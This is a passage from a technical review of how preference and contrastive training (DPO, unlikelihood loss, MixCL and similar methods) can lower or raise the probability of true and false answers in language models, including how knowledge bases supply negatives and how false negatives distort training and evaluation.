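This happens in real models, though it couldn't if each logit could change independently, because DPO would then raise Paris's logit, lower Montreal's and leave the rest unchanged. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss falls. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

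Their simplest experiments each used one prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

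The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. The network condenses the context into a vector h, and each token z has a vector W_z of its own. The logit of z is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, from the rejected token towards the preferred one, and the logit of any other token z therefore changes in proportion to

⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token, and some third token may lie further along it. For example, "No" and "Never" both express refusal, and the difference between their vectors can apparently point towards "Yes".

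For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the context vectors, called CHES:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the vectors h over all positions of the preferred and rejected responses. They took subsets of 512 pairs at different levels of the score and trained on each separately. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and at low scores they gained. Edit distance, which just counts differences in the text, did not predict the loss.

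The most worrying result came from an experiment that used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with preference pairs sampled from the model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

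None of these experiments tested factual pairs, but the warning seems to apply to them too. When a pair is made by replacing one name in a sentence, the two responses are nearly the same. The words before the name cancel exactly, because both probabilities contain the same factors for them, but the name and everything after it remain. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses, whereas a factual pair is useful precisely because its responses differ only in the false part. In mathematics, several groups have found that DPO lowers performance, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that when few responses are correct, there are few good responses to which the displaced probability can move. The same applies to factual questions, such as where someone was born, because they usually have just one right answer.

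### Penalties on answers the model already finds unlikely

Ren and Sutherland trace falling probabilities to a more basic cause than similar vectors. Suppose the remaining 0.05 in the running example all belongs to Lyon, and training lowers ln p(Lyon) directly, as the rejected half of DPO does. Suppose also that training doesn't raise a correct token at the same position. This is common in longer responses, because after the first difference the preferred and rejected responses continue from different contexts. A step of size 1 lowers Lyon's logit by 0.95 and raises each other city's logit by that city's probability. The new probabilities are Lyon 0.01, London 0.12, Paris 0.28 and Montreal 0.58.

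So a penalty on one false city has made the leading false city more likely and the true one less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, the probability of the penalised option always falls and that of the most probable remaining option always rises. The options in between tend to lose probability, more so when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised option was already unlikely.

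The unlikelihood loss largely avoids this. Its gradient is the one just used multiplied by p(n)/(1 − p(n)), which is about 0.05 for Lyon. One step would lower Lyon's probability from 0.050 to 0.047 and leave those of the other cities almost unchanged. DPO does not scale down the gradient for improbable negatives in this way. Its factor σ(−m) depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference, and at the start of training it is 0.5 whatever the negative's probability.

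In experiments with off-policy DPO, where the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than from the model, every tracked response lost probability, including the preferred responses and rephrasings. Probability shifted toward the model's own top choice at each position. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger gain than SFT had produced for the preferred responses it trained on directly (−130 to −90).

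One tested remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO penalizes them. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than the usual procedure, with a win rate of 47% as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. For factual training this looks risky, since it first teaches the model to assert the falsehoods. Choosing negatives to which the model already assigns high probability would be safer.

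Later work mostly confirms the effect but proposes different remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a bare softmax classifier, where it is again extreme when the negative is improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text, and attributes the effect to "easy negatives", for which DPO's weighting factor often fails to shrink the gradient enough. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises a model's own failed attempts, and identifies tokens within those attempts that training should not penalise.

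A chosen response's reward can fall during training without displacement in the strict sense. *ACPO* (2026) plots the implicit reward of each response, the β ln(π/π_ref) term from the DPO loss, for a vision-language model. The chosen reward rises early and then declines to about +2, while the rejected reward drops to −25. Because +2 is above zero, the chosen responses were still more likely than before training, although they had lost part of their early gain.

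Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement partly to the derivation of DPO. The KL term is meant to keep the model close to its reference on all possible responses, but they show that the same loss follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the two responses in the pair. This penalty is smallest when each response has 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If some response outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best solution lowers both members of the pair to that level or below. Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the KL term's function t ln t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, with (ln t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. This multiplies β by π_ref/π for each response, so the pull on a preferred response grows stronger as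 it loses probability. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

### Adding cross-entropy back

The usual repair is simpler. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the preferred response:

L = L_DPO + λ × (−ln π(y_w|x))

DPO gave the same loss whether Paris had a probability of 0.50 or 0.25, but the two losses now differ by 0.69λ. Liu, Lv and colleagues use this form for knowledge-graph triples because DPO alone tends to lower the probability of the false object rather than raise that of a true object that starts out very unlikely.

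The added term prevents the worst failures but doesn't remove every side effect. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, it stopped the refusal rate from dropping, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the rate more than the term did.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with the combined loss on 549 pairs about company filings, using λ = 0.5 and eight random seeds. In most pairs, the rejected response was a shortened copy of the chosen one with the numbers, dates and section references removed. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Accuracy still fell by 3.5 points on writing structured commands and by 30 points on sorting requests into five categories, a task absent from the preference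 pairs. It barely changed on extracting fields from a filing (−0.55 points). Yuan did not test the loss without the cross-entropy term, or cross-entropy alone, so it is unclear which part of the loss caused the damage.

Factual training with the combined loss needs the cross-entropy-only run too, since a good result may owe nothing to the DPO term.

### Contrast inside the network and contrast between models

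Many papers on knowledge and language models use the word "contrastive" for training that never lowers the probability of a false token directly. In *ERICA* (2020), by Qin, Lin and colleagues, the contrast is between vectors inside the network. They used Wikidata to label the relations between entities in a million Wikipedia documents. Given one entity and a relation, the training loss pulls the vector of the correct second entity towards that of the first, relative to the other entities in the document:

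L = −ln [exp(cos(e_1, e_2)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(e_1, e_k)/τ)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The formula looks like cross-entropy, but the sum runs over entities in a document instead of tokens in a vocabulary. A second loss does the same for pairs of entities that share a relation. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks and classify text rather than write it. On a test of extracting relations from documents, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 30.4 to 37.8 with 1% of the training data, but by only 1.4 points with all of it. The test measures how well a model reads facts in a given text, not how well it recalls them.

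*KaLM* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that generate text. For each triple, the network turns a description of the subject and relation into one vector and a description of the object into another. One loss brings these two vectors together and separates them from the objects of other triples in the batch. A second, ordinary cross-entropy loss trains the model to complete the triple, mainly to preserve its ability to write. The false objects are used only in the first loss, where they are compared with the true one as vectors. Better question answering after such training could come from either loss. Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training on triples makes poor use of the facts by itself. They cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on randomly mismatched triples did as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones at tasks such as recognising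 names.

A further family makes its contrast at answer time, between two models. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, leave the main model unchanged and train a second one to be bad at facts. Whenever the system generates a token, it subtracts the second model's logits from the main model's:

output = softmax(u_main − β × u_second)

Only tokens that the main model already scores highly are eligible, which keeps the subtraction from promoting nonsense. When β is 1, subtracting logits amounts to dividing the main model's probabilities by the second model's. If the second model gives Paris 0.10 and Montreal 0.70, and agrees with the main model on the rest, Paris rises from 0.30 to 0.53 and Montreal falls from 0.50 to 0.13, before any tokens are excluded.

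The second model learns from correct answers, with a modified loss on the tokens that carry the fact. Guo and colleagues describe this loss as negative, which would reward wrong tokens, but their formula reduces to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight α on those tokens. They set α to 0 for their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so the second model got no training on the correct facts. The method raised the average TruthfulQA score of Llama 2 7B-Chat from 40.1 to 53.2, compared with 42.2 for the unmodified 70B model. These scores are based on the probabilities the system assigns to prepared answers, not on text it writes. The method leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so keeping the improvement requires running both models for every token.

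## How a knowledge base supplies false alternatives

A knowledge base records facts, so a developer who needs false statements has to construct them. There are three common ways to do this, which all work for a triple such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw):

- Replace Warsaw with another entity of the same type, such as Lisbon.
- Search a text collection for a passage that is related to Curie but doesn't answer the question. A passage about her daughter Irène, who was born in Paris, would supply "Paris".
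- Ask the model where Curie was born and compare its answers with the base. If it sometimes answers "Kraków", then "Kraków" becomes the negative.

Replacement takes the least computation because it needs neither a search engine nor the model. Restricting replacements to one type produces more useful negatives. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) gives the example of (Tom Cruise, starred in, Top Gun). A random draw from the whole base might replace the film with London or Mount Everest, which would teach a model very little. A model learns more from other films, such as Inception.

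Sun and colleagues use retrieved passages, and Liu, Lv and colleagues use the model's own answers. Both groups aim for hard negatives, which are false continuations to which the model assigns a high probability.

### Why hard negatives teach more

Suppose a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.40, Paris 0.30 and Mount Everest 0.0001. A common contrastive loss compares the true answer with a single negative and ignores everything else:

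L = −ln [p(true) / (p(true) + p(negative))]

With Paris as the negative, the loss is 0.56 and its gradient with respect to Paris's logit is 0.43. With Mount Everest as the negative, both are about 0.00025, so the training step changes almost nothing. DPO's gradient doesn't shrink in this way, but penalising an improbable answer with DPO raises the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is known as the squeezing effect. Both losses therefore work better with hard negatives such as Paris.

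*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) compared two ways of choosing wrong entities to train a model for entity linking, the task of matching a phrase in a text to the entity it refers to. Training compared each correct entity with 63 wrong ones. When the wrong entities were chosen at random, the correct one was among the model's top 64 candidates for 81.8% of test phrases. When they included wrong entities that the model itself scored highly, this rose to 84.9%. The model trained with random entities relied more on matching words, probably because that was enough to tell the correct entity from random ones.

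They also give a theoretical reason for drawing negatives from the model's own distribution. A contrastive loss over a few candidates approximates the cross-entropy loss over all of them, but its gradient is biased. With negatives from the model, the bias disappears once the model's distribution matches the data. This argument applies only partly to language models. At a single position, softmax already sums over the whole vocabulary, so no approximation is needed. The argument is more relevant to whole answers, which are too numerous to score one by one.

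### Why hard negatives are more often true

A model usually ranks an answer highly because its training text supports that answer, which is also evidence that the answer is true. Picking highly ranked answers as hard negatives therefore tends to produce false negatives, which are true answers that training wrongly treats as false.

Zhang, Zhang and Molybog (2023), in *HaSa*, used two benchmark knowledge graphs to show that generated negatives can be true. They hid 30% of the training triples, generated negatives from the rest, and counted how many matched the hidden facts. Sampling entities that the model scored highly produced far more of these false negatives than sampling without regard to the question. The false negatives also tended to be closer to the subject in the graph.

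They used this second finding to correct the loss. Let E_hard be the average exponentiated score of the hard negatives, E_true the same average for those that are actually true, and τ the assumed share of true ones. The average for the genuinely false negatives is then

E_false = (E_hard − τ × E_true) / (1 − τ)

Nobody knows which negatives are true, so Zhang and colleagues estimate E_true from entities within two steps of the subject. Their task was to predict the missing object of a triple. On one graph, the correct object came first for 30.3% of test queries with simple negatives, 34.1% with hard negatives, and 35.1% with the correction. On the other, the figures were 18.6%, 20.9% and 22.0%. Hard negatives raised these figures more than the correction did, although they worsened the average rank of the correct object on both graphs.

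False negatives are a much greater risk for a language-model method that takes only the model's top few answers than for knowledge-graph embedding methods, which choose among thousands of entities, most of them plainly wrong. For embedding methods, *Efficient, Simple and Automated Negative Sampling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2020) describes false negatives as few and "empirically not a concern". The best settings of τ in *HaSa* were also tiny, at 0.00002 and 0.0001.

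*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) includes an example entry that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits Russia and France. A negative drawn at random from about 200 countries would be one of those two roughly 1% of the time. But if the negatives come from the model's four most probable answers, and these are Poland, France, Russia and Germany, removing Poland leaves three "negatives", two of which are correct answers.

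### Absence from a knowledge base

A relation can have several correct objects, but a true answer can also differ from the one in the knowledge base for other reasons. The table shows how a simple comparison would misjudge five answers about Curie.

| Case | Object in the base | Model's answer | Why the answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct objects | Citizen of Poland | France | She was also a French citizen |
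| Alias | Born in Warsaw | Warszawa | This is the city's Polish name |
| Less specific answer | Born in Warsaw | Poland | Warsaw is in Poland |
| Change over time | Country of birth: Poland | Russian Empire | It ruled Warsaw in 1867 |
| Missing fact | Nobel Prize in Physics | Nobel Prize in Chemistry | She won both |

Some of these mistakes are avoidable. A list of alternative names identifies "Warszawa" as another name for Warsaw, and a triple such as (Warsaw, located in, Poland) shows that "Poland" is compatible with the recorded answer. Dates, if the base records them, help with borders and jobs that have changed. But checking the base cannot recover a fact it lacks.

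*CAKE* (2022) reduces the risk of false negatives by treating a replaced object as definitely false only if the relation allows a single object. This is reasonable in a graph where each city is a separate node, but less safe in free text, where "Warsaw", "Warszawa" and "Poland" can all be true answers for one person's birthplace. *Entity Aware Negative Sampling with Auxiliary Loss of False Negative Prediction* (2022) accepts hard negatives of every kind and trains the model to predict which are false negatives, so that it can reduce their scores.

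Under the closed-world assumption, a triple missing from the knowledge base is false, which is sensible for a company's list of employees. Under the open-world assumption, its truth is unknown, which is the usual reading of a web-scale base. Razniewski and colleagues point out that both assumptions have serious drawbacks. The closed-world assumption correctly rules out that Curie was Australian, but it also wrongly rules out that she was French. The open-world assumption avoids that mistake but never allows the answer "no".

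Developers need more evidence that a triple is false than its absence from the knowledge base. They can show that the base is complete for a particular relation. For example, if a reliable text gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the base lists 218, developers can safely assume that nobody else has won the prize. They can also record important negative facts directly, such as that Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. This works only for selected facts, because there are practically unlimited true negative statements.

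### What happens when training punishes a true answer

Suppose a model answers the citizenship question with probabilities of 0.40 for Poland, 0.40 for France, 0.10 for Russia and 0.10 for Australia. The base lists only Poland, so the unlikelihood loss treats France as a negative even though it is also a true answer. After one step of size 1 on the logits, France falls to 0.27 and Poland rises to 0.52. Russia and Australia each rise to about 0.11, although Australia is the only false answer of the four.

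The damage is worst for facts to which the model already assigns high probability, because the unlikelihood loss penalizes probable answers most heavily. DPO would also train the model to prefer one true answer to another.

A developer might not notice this if the test set comes from the same knowledge base as the training pairs. Such a test set counts "Poland" as correct and "France" as wrong, so the model's score improves as training makes it less likely to answer "France", even though Curie was French.

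### Errors inside the knowledge base

Knowledge bases also contain false triples. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) cites a precision of 74% for NELL, a graph extracted automatically from the web, which implies roughly 0.6 million false triples. NELL is probably less accurate than Wikidata, which people edit directly. Still, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses validation rules to find invalid triples in DBpedia, another widely used graph. Language models also make mistakes when they extract triples. According to *TripleGrader* (2026), their triples can contain unresolved pronouns or relations that the source text never stated, so people usually have to review them.

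Real errors in knowledge bases tend to be subtle. Zhang contrasts an absurd triple that random replacement might produce, (Newton, nationality, Google), with a plausible but wrong one, (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China). Lee was born in San Francisco. If a knowledge base contained the false triple about him and the model answered "San Francisco", a contrastive method would treat that correct answer as the negative and raise the probability of "China". Ordinary fine-tuning would also train on the false triple, but it wouldn't specifically penalize the correct answer.

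### A test of coverage with Ukrainian court citations

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how strongly missing entries in a reference can distort an estimate of factual errors. Four commercial models answered 100 legal questions. A program extracted the articles of law they cited and calculated citation grounding, the share of those articles that appeared in a reference graph. The graph was extracted from Ukraine's national register of court decisions and links each decision to the articles it cites.

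Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers against two versions of the graph, built about ten weeks apart:

| | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | about 467,000 | 331 million |
| Articles and other provisions | 21,736 | 316,899 |
| Citations apparently false | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

The sparse graph lacked whole sections of law. For a question about customs violations, a fifth system cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover that subject, but the sparse graph contained none of them. Ovcharov checked the 54 distinct citations from this system that the sparse graph had rejected against a separate register of legislation and found that all of them were real.

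The dense graph rejected only four distinct citations. Two were fabrications, including Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no collected decision had cited. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, was not in any edition in the register. It may have been repealed, but Ovcharov could not rule out a gap in the register.

The two graphs also differed in the kinds of law they covered, so Ovcharov tested coverage separately by simulating smaller versions of the dense graph. If each citation record survives with probability p, an article with k records remains in the graph with probability

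1 − (1 − p)^k

If each citation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kept, an article cited 5,000 times is almost certain to remain in the graph, while one cited 100 times has about a 10% chance. Scoring against a sparse graph therefore penalises models for citing rarely used law. This simulation reproduced the original sparse-graph scores with an average error of 0.018, without using any information about the models' quality. It took about 9.6 million records, some twenty times as many as in the sparse graph, to bring all four models within 0.05 of their full-graph scores.

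Greater coverage did not make the score useful for comparing models. When Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions, no two models differed reliably at any graph size. With the sparse graph, the apparent differences mostly reflected coverage, and with the dense one, almost every citation passed. A larger set of questions might still separate the models. The dense graph also accepts some citations it shouldn't, since it has 356 entries for a constitution with 161 articles.

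An earlier version of the paper presented the results from the sparse graph as reliable and described the 54 false alarms as a sign that the metric was conservative. The same mistake in a training pipeline would be worse than a misleading score, because a developer who used the sparse graph to select negatives would train models not to cite the relevant customs law.

### Preference pairs from corrupted citations

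Ovcharov also used the graph to build training data for DPO, in a method called Citation Grounding DPO (CG-DPO). Each training pair starts from the citations in a real decision. The preferred text contains the original citations, and the rejected text has one of them changed, so the method doesn't rely on missing entries. There were 2,244 pairs, one for each selected decision from 2024.

The program chose among four corruptions at random. The first replaced an article number with another from the same legal code, for example Article 625 of the Civil Code with Article 130. The second replaced the legal code and kept the article number. The third inserted a number between 9000 and 9999, far higher than any article number in a Ukrainian code. The fourth was supposed to cite a law passed after the decision, but the program did not check dates and picked a random article from another legal code,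 so this corruption was effectively the same as the second.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to distinguish preferred texts from rejected ones with 99.7% accuracy, averaged over three runs, and passed 95% within 30 of the 339 training steps. Ovcharov argues that this is weak evidence of legal knowledge, because the model can often pick out the rejected text without working out which law applies to the case. Both texts in a pair come from the same template and differ in one citation. In about a quarter of the pairs, the model can identify the corrupted citation by the length of its number, and in about half, the named code doesn't fit the surrounding text.

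High ranking accuracy doesn't mean the model became more likely to write the correct citation. Ovcharov did not test the trained model's answers to open questions or compare the method with SFT on the correct texts.

An invented citation, such as Article 9412, is the safest negative because it is certainly false, but it is also the least informative because a model would rarely cite it anyway. Ovcharov suggests harder corruptions, such as neighbouring articles from the same chapter or provisions that were no longer in force, which would be closer to the mistakes that matter in practice. But a neighbouring article may also apply to the case, so someone would have to check that each corrupted citation was wrong.

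### Corrupted summaries

Researchers had already tried many ways of corrupting text in work on summarisation, where the reference is the source article. A faithful summary should contain only what the article supports, so the closed-world assumption is part of the task, which avoids most of the problems with missing facts. The drawback is that true statements the article doesn't support count as errors.

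Cao and Wang (2021) built the negatives for *CLIFF* from reference summaries and a model's own output. For a sentence about an owl found in Flintshire, one method replaced "Flintshire" with another place from the article, while another masked it and let a language model fill the gap. They also had a summariser rewrite the end of a reference summary or write a complete summary. They kept a complete summary as a negative only if the model had assigned a low probability to the start of a name or number.

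This last choice is based on their study of 600 generated summaries. Models tended to be less confident in unsupported names than in true ones that the article didn't mention. In one summary, the first token of "Manchester City", which was an error, had a probability of 0.10, while the "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was correct background knowledge, had a probability of 0.92. Selecting low-confidence output therefore makes the negative examples somewhat easier to tell from true statements, in order to avoid penalizing statements that are true.

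The training loss combined cross-entropy with a contrast between the internal vectors of correct summaries and incorrect ones (the negatives). Judges compared the resulting summaries with those of a model trained with cross-entropy alone. On XSum, a set of short news summaries, they rated the contrastive model's summary more factually consistent in 31.3% of comparisons and less consistent in 7.0%, with the rest tied. A version that used summaries of other articles as negatives won 21.7% and lost 10.3%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the two versions did about equally well. With BART as the base model, the contrastive loss also beat unlikelihood training on the same negatives in 12 of 14 automatic comparisons, though often by very little.

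In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) designed corruptions to imitate particular errors in summaries of conversations. They swapped nouns to confuse who did what, swapped verbs, and hid numbers or deleted sentences from the conversation before asking a model to summarise it. Swapping can produce false negatives even here, since "Anna married Tom" means the same as "Tom married Anna". In a human evaluation of 100 conversations, the share of BART summaries that referred to the wrong person or thing fell from 37% to 17%. However, training also included a separate loss that taught the model to track speakers, and Tang and colleagues think this loss probably caused the large drop. Their results don't show how much the negatives contributed.

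Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, did separate the parts. One component, the corrector, edited the reference summaries to replace or remove names that the article didn't support. Another, the contrastor, added a contrastive loss with swapped names. They measured the share of XSum summaries in which an automatic checker found an error:

| Fine-tuning | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 59.3% |
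| Contrastor only | 57.6% |
| Corrector only | 39.0% |
| Both | 38.9% |

Swapping in a name from the same article worked slightly better than using one from elsewhere (57.6% vs. 59.1%), as expected if harder negatives are more useful for training. But correcting the training summaries reduced errors by about 20 points, and adding the contrastive loss to that made almost no difference. The corrector also mishandled aliases. When an article mentioned only "Arteta", the corrector shortened "Mikel Arteta" in the reference summary, although the full name was correct.

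## Contrasting true and false spans in dialogue

Unlike a summary, an answer that a chatbot gives from its weights has no source article to check it against, so a developer who wants to train the chatbot against false statements has to find both the true and the false versions elsewhere. In December 2022, Sun and colleagues published an early method for this called MixCL (mixed contrastive learning). It takes a correct sentence from Wikipedia, replaces part of it with words from an unsuitable passage, and trains the model to make the original tokens more likely and the replacement tokens less likely.

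Before training BART, the researchers had three experts read 200 of its conversational replies to see what needed correcting. About 9% of the replies had a wrong name, date or place, such as 1891 instead of 1847 for the publication of *Jane Eyre*. Another 11.5% made a different kind of false statement, such as that deer hunting is illegal in the United States. A further 27% were irrelevant or confused, such as one that described the history of football when the user had asked how many teams the NFL has. Swapping one name, date or place for another can imitate the *Jane Eyre* mistake, but not the one about deer hunting.

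### Building a half-true sentence

Each training example starts with a conversation and a correct, relevant passage marked by human annotators. Sun and colleagues get the negative passages for MixCL in two ways. They use a search tool to find Wikipedia passages that share distinctive words with the conversation, and drop any that match the correct passage. They also have the model write passages, then use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to filter out those whose content the correct passage already contains.

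Next, one program finds named entities in the correct passage and the negative one, and another finds grammatical units such as noun phrases. The entities are meant to help correct false statements, and the phrases irrelevant ones. MixCL then replaces a random span in the correct passage with a span of the same type from the negative. In the Thierry Henry example, "He was born and raised in Paris" becomes "He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada". Each example uses eight negatives.

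The filters apply to the negative passages but not to the mixed sentences, so some false negatives can remain. For example, if the correct passage states that Henry played for Arsenal and a retrieved passage mentions Barcelona, the mixed sentence could be "Henry played for Barcelona." This is also true, but MixCL would train the model not to generate it.

### A loss with a label for each token

Every token in the mixed sentence z̃ has a label φ, which is 1 if the token came from the correct passage and 0 if it came from the negative. With x as the conversation, the loss is

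l_mix = −Σ_j [φ_j ln p(z̃_j | z̃_<j, x) + (1 − φ_j) ln(1 − p(z̃_j | z̃_<j, x))]

The first term is cross-entropy on the tokens labelled 1, and the second is the unlikelihood loss on the tokens labelled 0. Together they make "He was born and raised in" more likely and "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" less likely.

The formula does not directly contrast "Paris" with "Montreal", because "Paris" isn't in the mixed sentence. Where "Montreal" appears, the formula only penalises it, which shifts probability to other tokens that were already likely. The probability of "Paris" is raised directly only by mixed sentences that change a different span, or by other parts of the training objective.

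Names that span several tokens create another problem. Suppose the model gives "Montreal" a probability of 0.20 after "raised in", "Quebec" 0.80 after "Montreal", and "Canada" 0.95 after "Quebec" (ignoring the commas). The unlikelihood losses are 0.22, 1.61 and 3.00. "Montreal" makes the sentence false but accounts for less than 5% of the total loss. The rest comes from "Quebec" and "Canada", which correctly give Montreal's location.

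The tokens after the swapped span cause a more serious problem, which the example doesn't show because its span comes at the end. A longer sentence might read "Henry was born in Paris, the capital of France, and began his career at Monaco." After the swap it becomes "Henry was born in Montreal, Quebec, Canada, the capital of France, and began his career at Monaco." Everything after "Canada" still has the label 1, so the loss raises the probability of "France" after "Montreal, Quebec, Canada, the capital of", which trains the model on a new falsehood.

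But the same labels help with "Monaco", because Henry did begin his career there, wherever he was born. The model learns to return to the truth after a mistake, which it cannot learn from teacher forcing on correct text. Whether the labels help or harm depends on how closely the later words depend on the swapped span. A simple alternative, which Sun and colleagues did not test, would be to ignore every token after the swap. This would avoid the false lesson about France but lose the useful one about Monaco.

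The full training objective combines three losses:

J = α₁ L_MLE + α₂ L_MCL + α₃ L_LM

L_MLE is cross-entropy on the human reply in the conversation, and L_MCL is the sum of the mixed-sentence losses. L_LM trains the model to restore damaged Wikipedia text so that it forgets fewer of the facts it learned earlier. Their weights start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and move gradually to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Each loss has its own prompt. The model sees the mixed sentences under a prompt for "knowledge identification" and writes replies under one for "response generation", so what it learns about Montreal has to carry over from the first task to the second.

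### More factual replies on familiar topics

Sun and colleagues trained BART-Large (400 million parameters) on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics. Contributors could draw on Wikipedia passages as they wrote. The "seen" test set covers topics that appear in the training conversations, and the "unseen" test set covers topics that don't.

Three experts rated replies to 100 examples from each test set as factual (1) or not (0), using Google to check the facts. On seen topics, BART averaged 0.76 and MixCL 0.89. On unseen topics, they averaged 0.82 and 0.87. Replies written by people averaged 0.98 on seen topics and 0.95 on unseen ones. With 100 examples, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.05, if the samples are treated as independent. MixCL's gain on seen topics is therefore probably real, but its gain on unseen topics could easily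 be chance.

MixCL's replies were also more informative than BART's, so it did not get these scores by saying less. On a scale from 0 to 2, its replies scored 1.71 for informativeness against BART's 1.51 on seen topics, and 1.67 against 1.50 on unseen ones. It still made mistakes, such as calling the Winnipeg Fire Department one of the largest in the world in a conversation about paramedics.

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They scored these versions only by word overlap. F1 compares the model's reply with the human one, and knowledge F1 compares it with the Wikipedia sentence that the human used.

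| Version | F1, seen | Knowledge F1, seen | F1, unseen | Knowledge F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MixCL | 21.6 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| No model-written negatives | 21.3 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| Random instead of hard negatives | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| No contrastive loss | 21.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| No Wikipedia loss | 21.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy on replies only | 20.9 | 18.9 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

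Removing the contrastive loss lowered knowledge F1 on seen topics by 3.2 points, but the drop may not be due entirely to losing the penalty on false tokens. Most tokens in a mixed sentence come from the correct passage and have the label 1. Removing the loss therefore also removes the model's training on correct passages, and repeating those passages raises knowledge F1.

The version with random negatives keeps that training and scored 20.8, so about half of the 3.2 points remained without hard negatives. The share was similar on unseen topics. Some of this may come from the correct passages alone. A control model trained on the same passages with cross-entropy and no swaps would test this, but none was included. On unseen topics, the Wikipedia loss mattered slightly more than the contrastive one, which suggests that keeping old facts was at least as important there as suppressing false ones.

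### Why word overlap is a poor test of truth

Suppose the reference reply is "Jane Eyre was published in 1847". The false reply "Jane Eyre was published in 1891" shares five of its six words and has an F1 of 0.83. The true reply "It came out in 1847" has an F1 of only 0.36.

In the same experiment, human ratings of factuality did not always agree with knowledge F1. On seen topics, MSDP, a prompting method, scored almost as high as MixCL on knowledge F1 (21.7 against 22.3) but much lower on factuality (0.71 against 0.89). On unseen topics, it scored higher than MixCL on knowledge F1 (20.3 against 18.0) but lower on factuality (0.82 against 0.87). A model can also lose points for a good answer. When asked about the grades needed to become valedictorian, MixCL replied that some universities award the title for contributions to the school. Sun and colleagues considered this appropriate, although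 the human had used a different fact.

The reference replies are not a reliable standard of truth either. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 human replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training data with the Wikipedia snippets supplied to the writers. In 62% of the replies, at least some content had no support in the snippet. Dziri and colleagues call all such content "hallucination", even if it is true, and about half of it consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, so the 62% is not a rate of factual errors. But because the reference replies include such content, a model can raise its F1 by inventing personal preferences, as the human writers may have done.

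Overlap with the Wikipedia text has a different weakness, because a model can raise it by copying. In the audit, 36% of CTRL's replies had unsupported content, compared with 81% of GPT-2's. But another 42% of CTRL's replies ignored the conversation, mostly by repeating large parts of the Wikipedia text.

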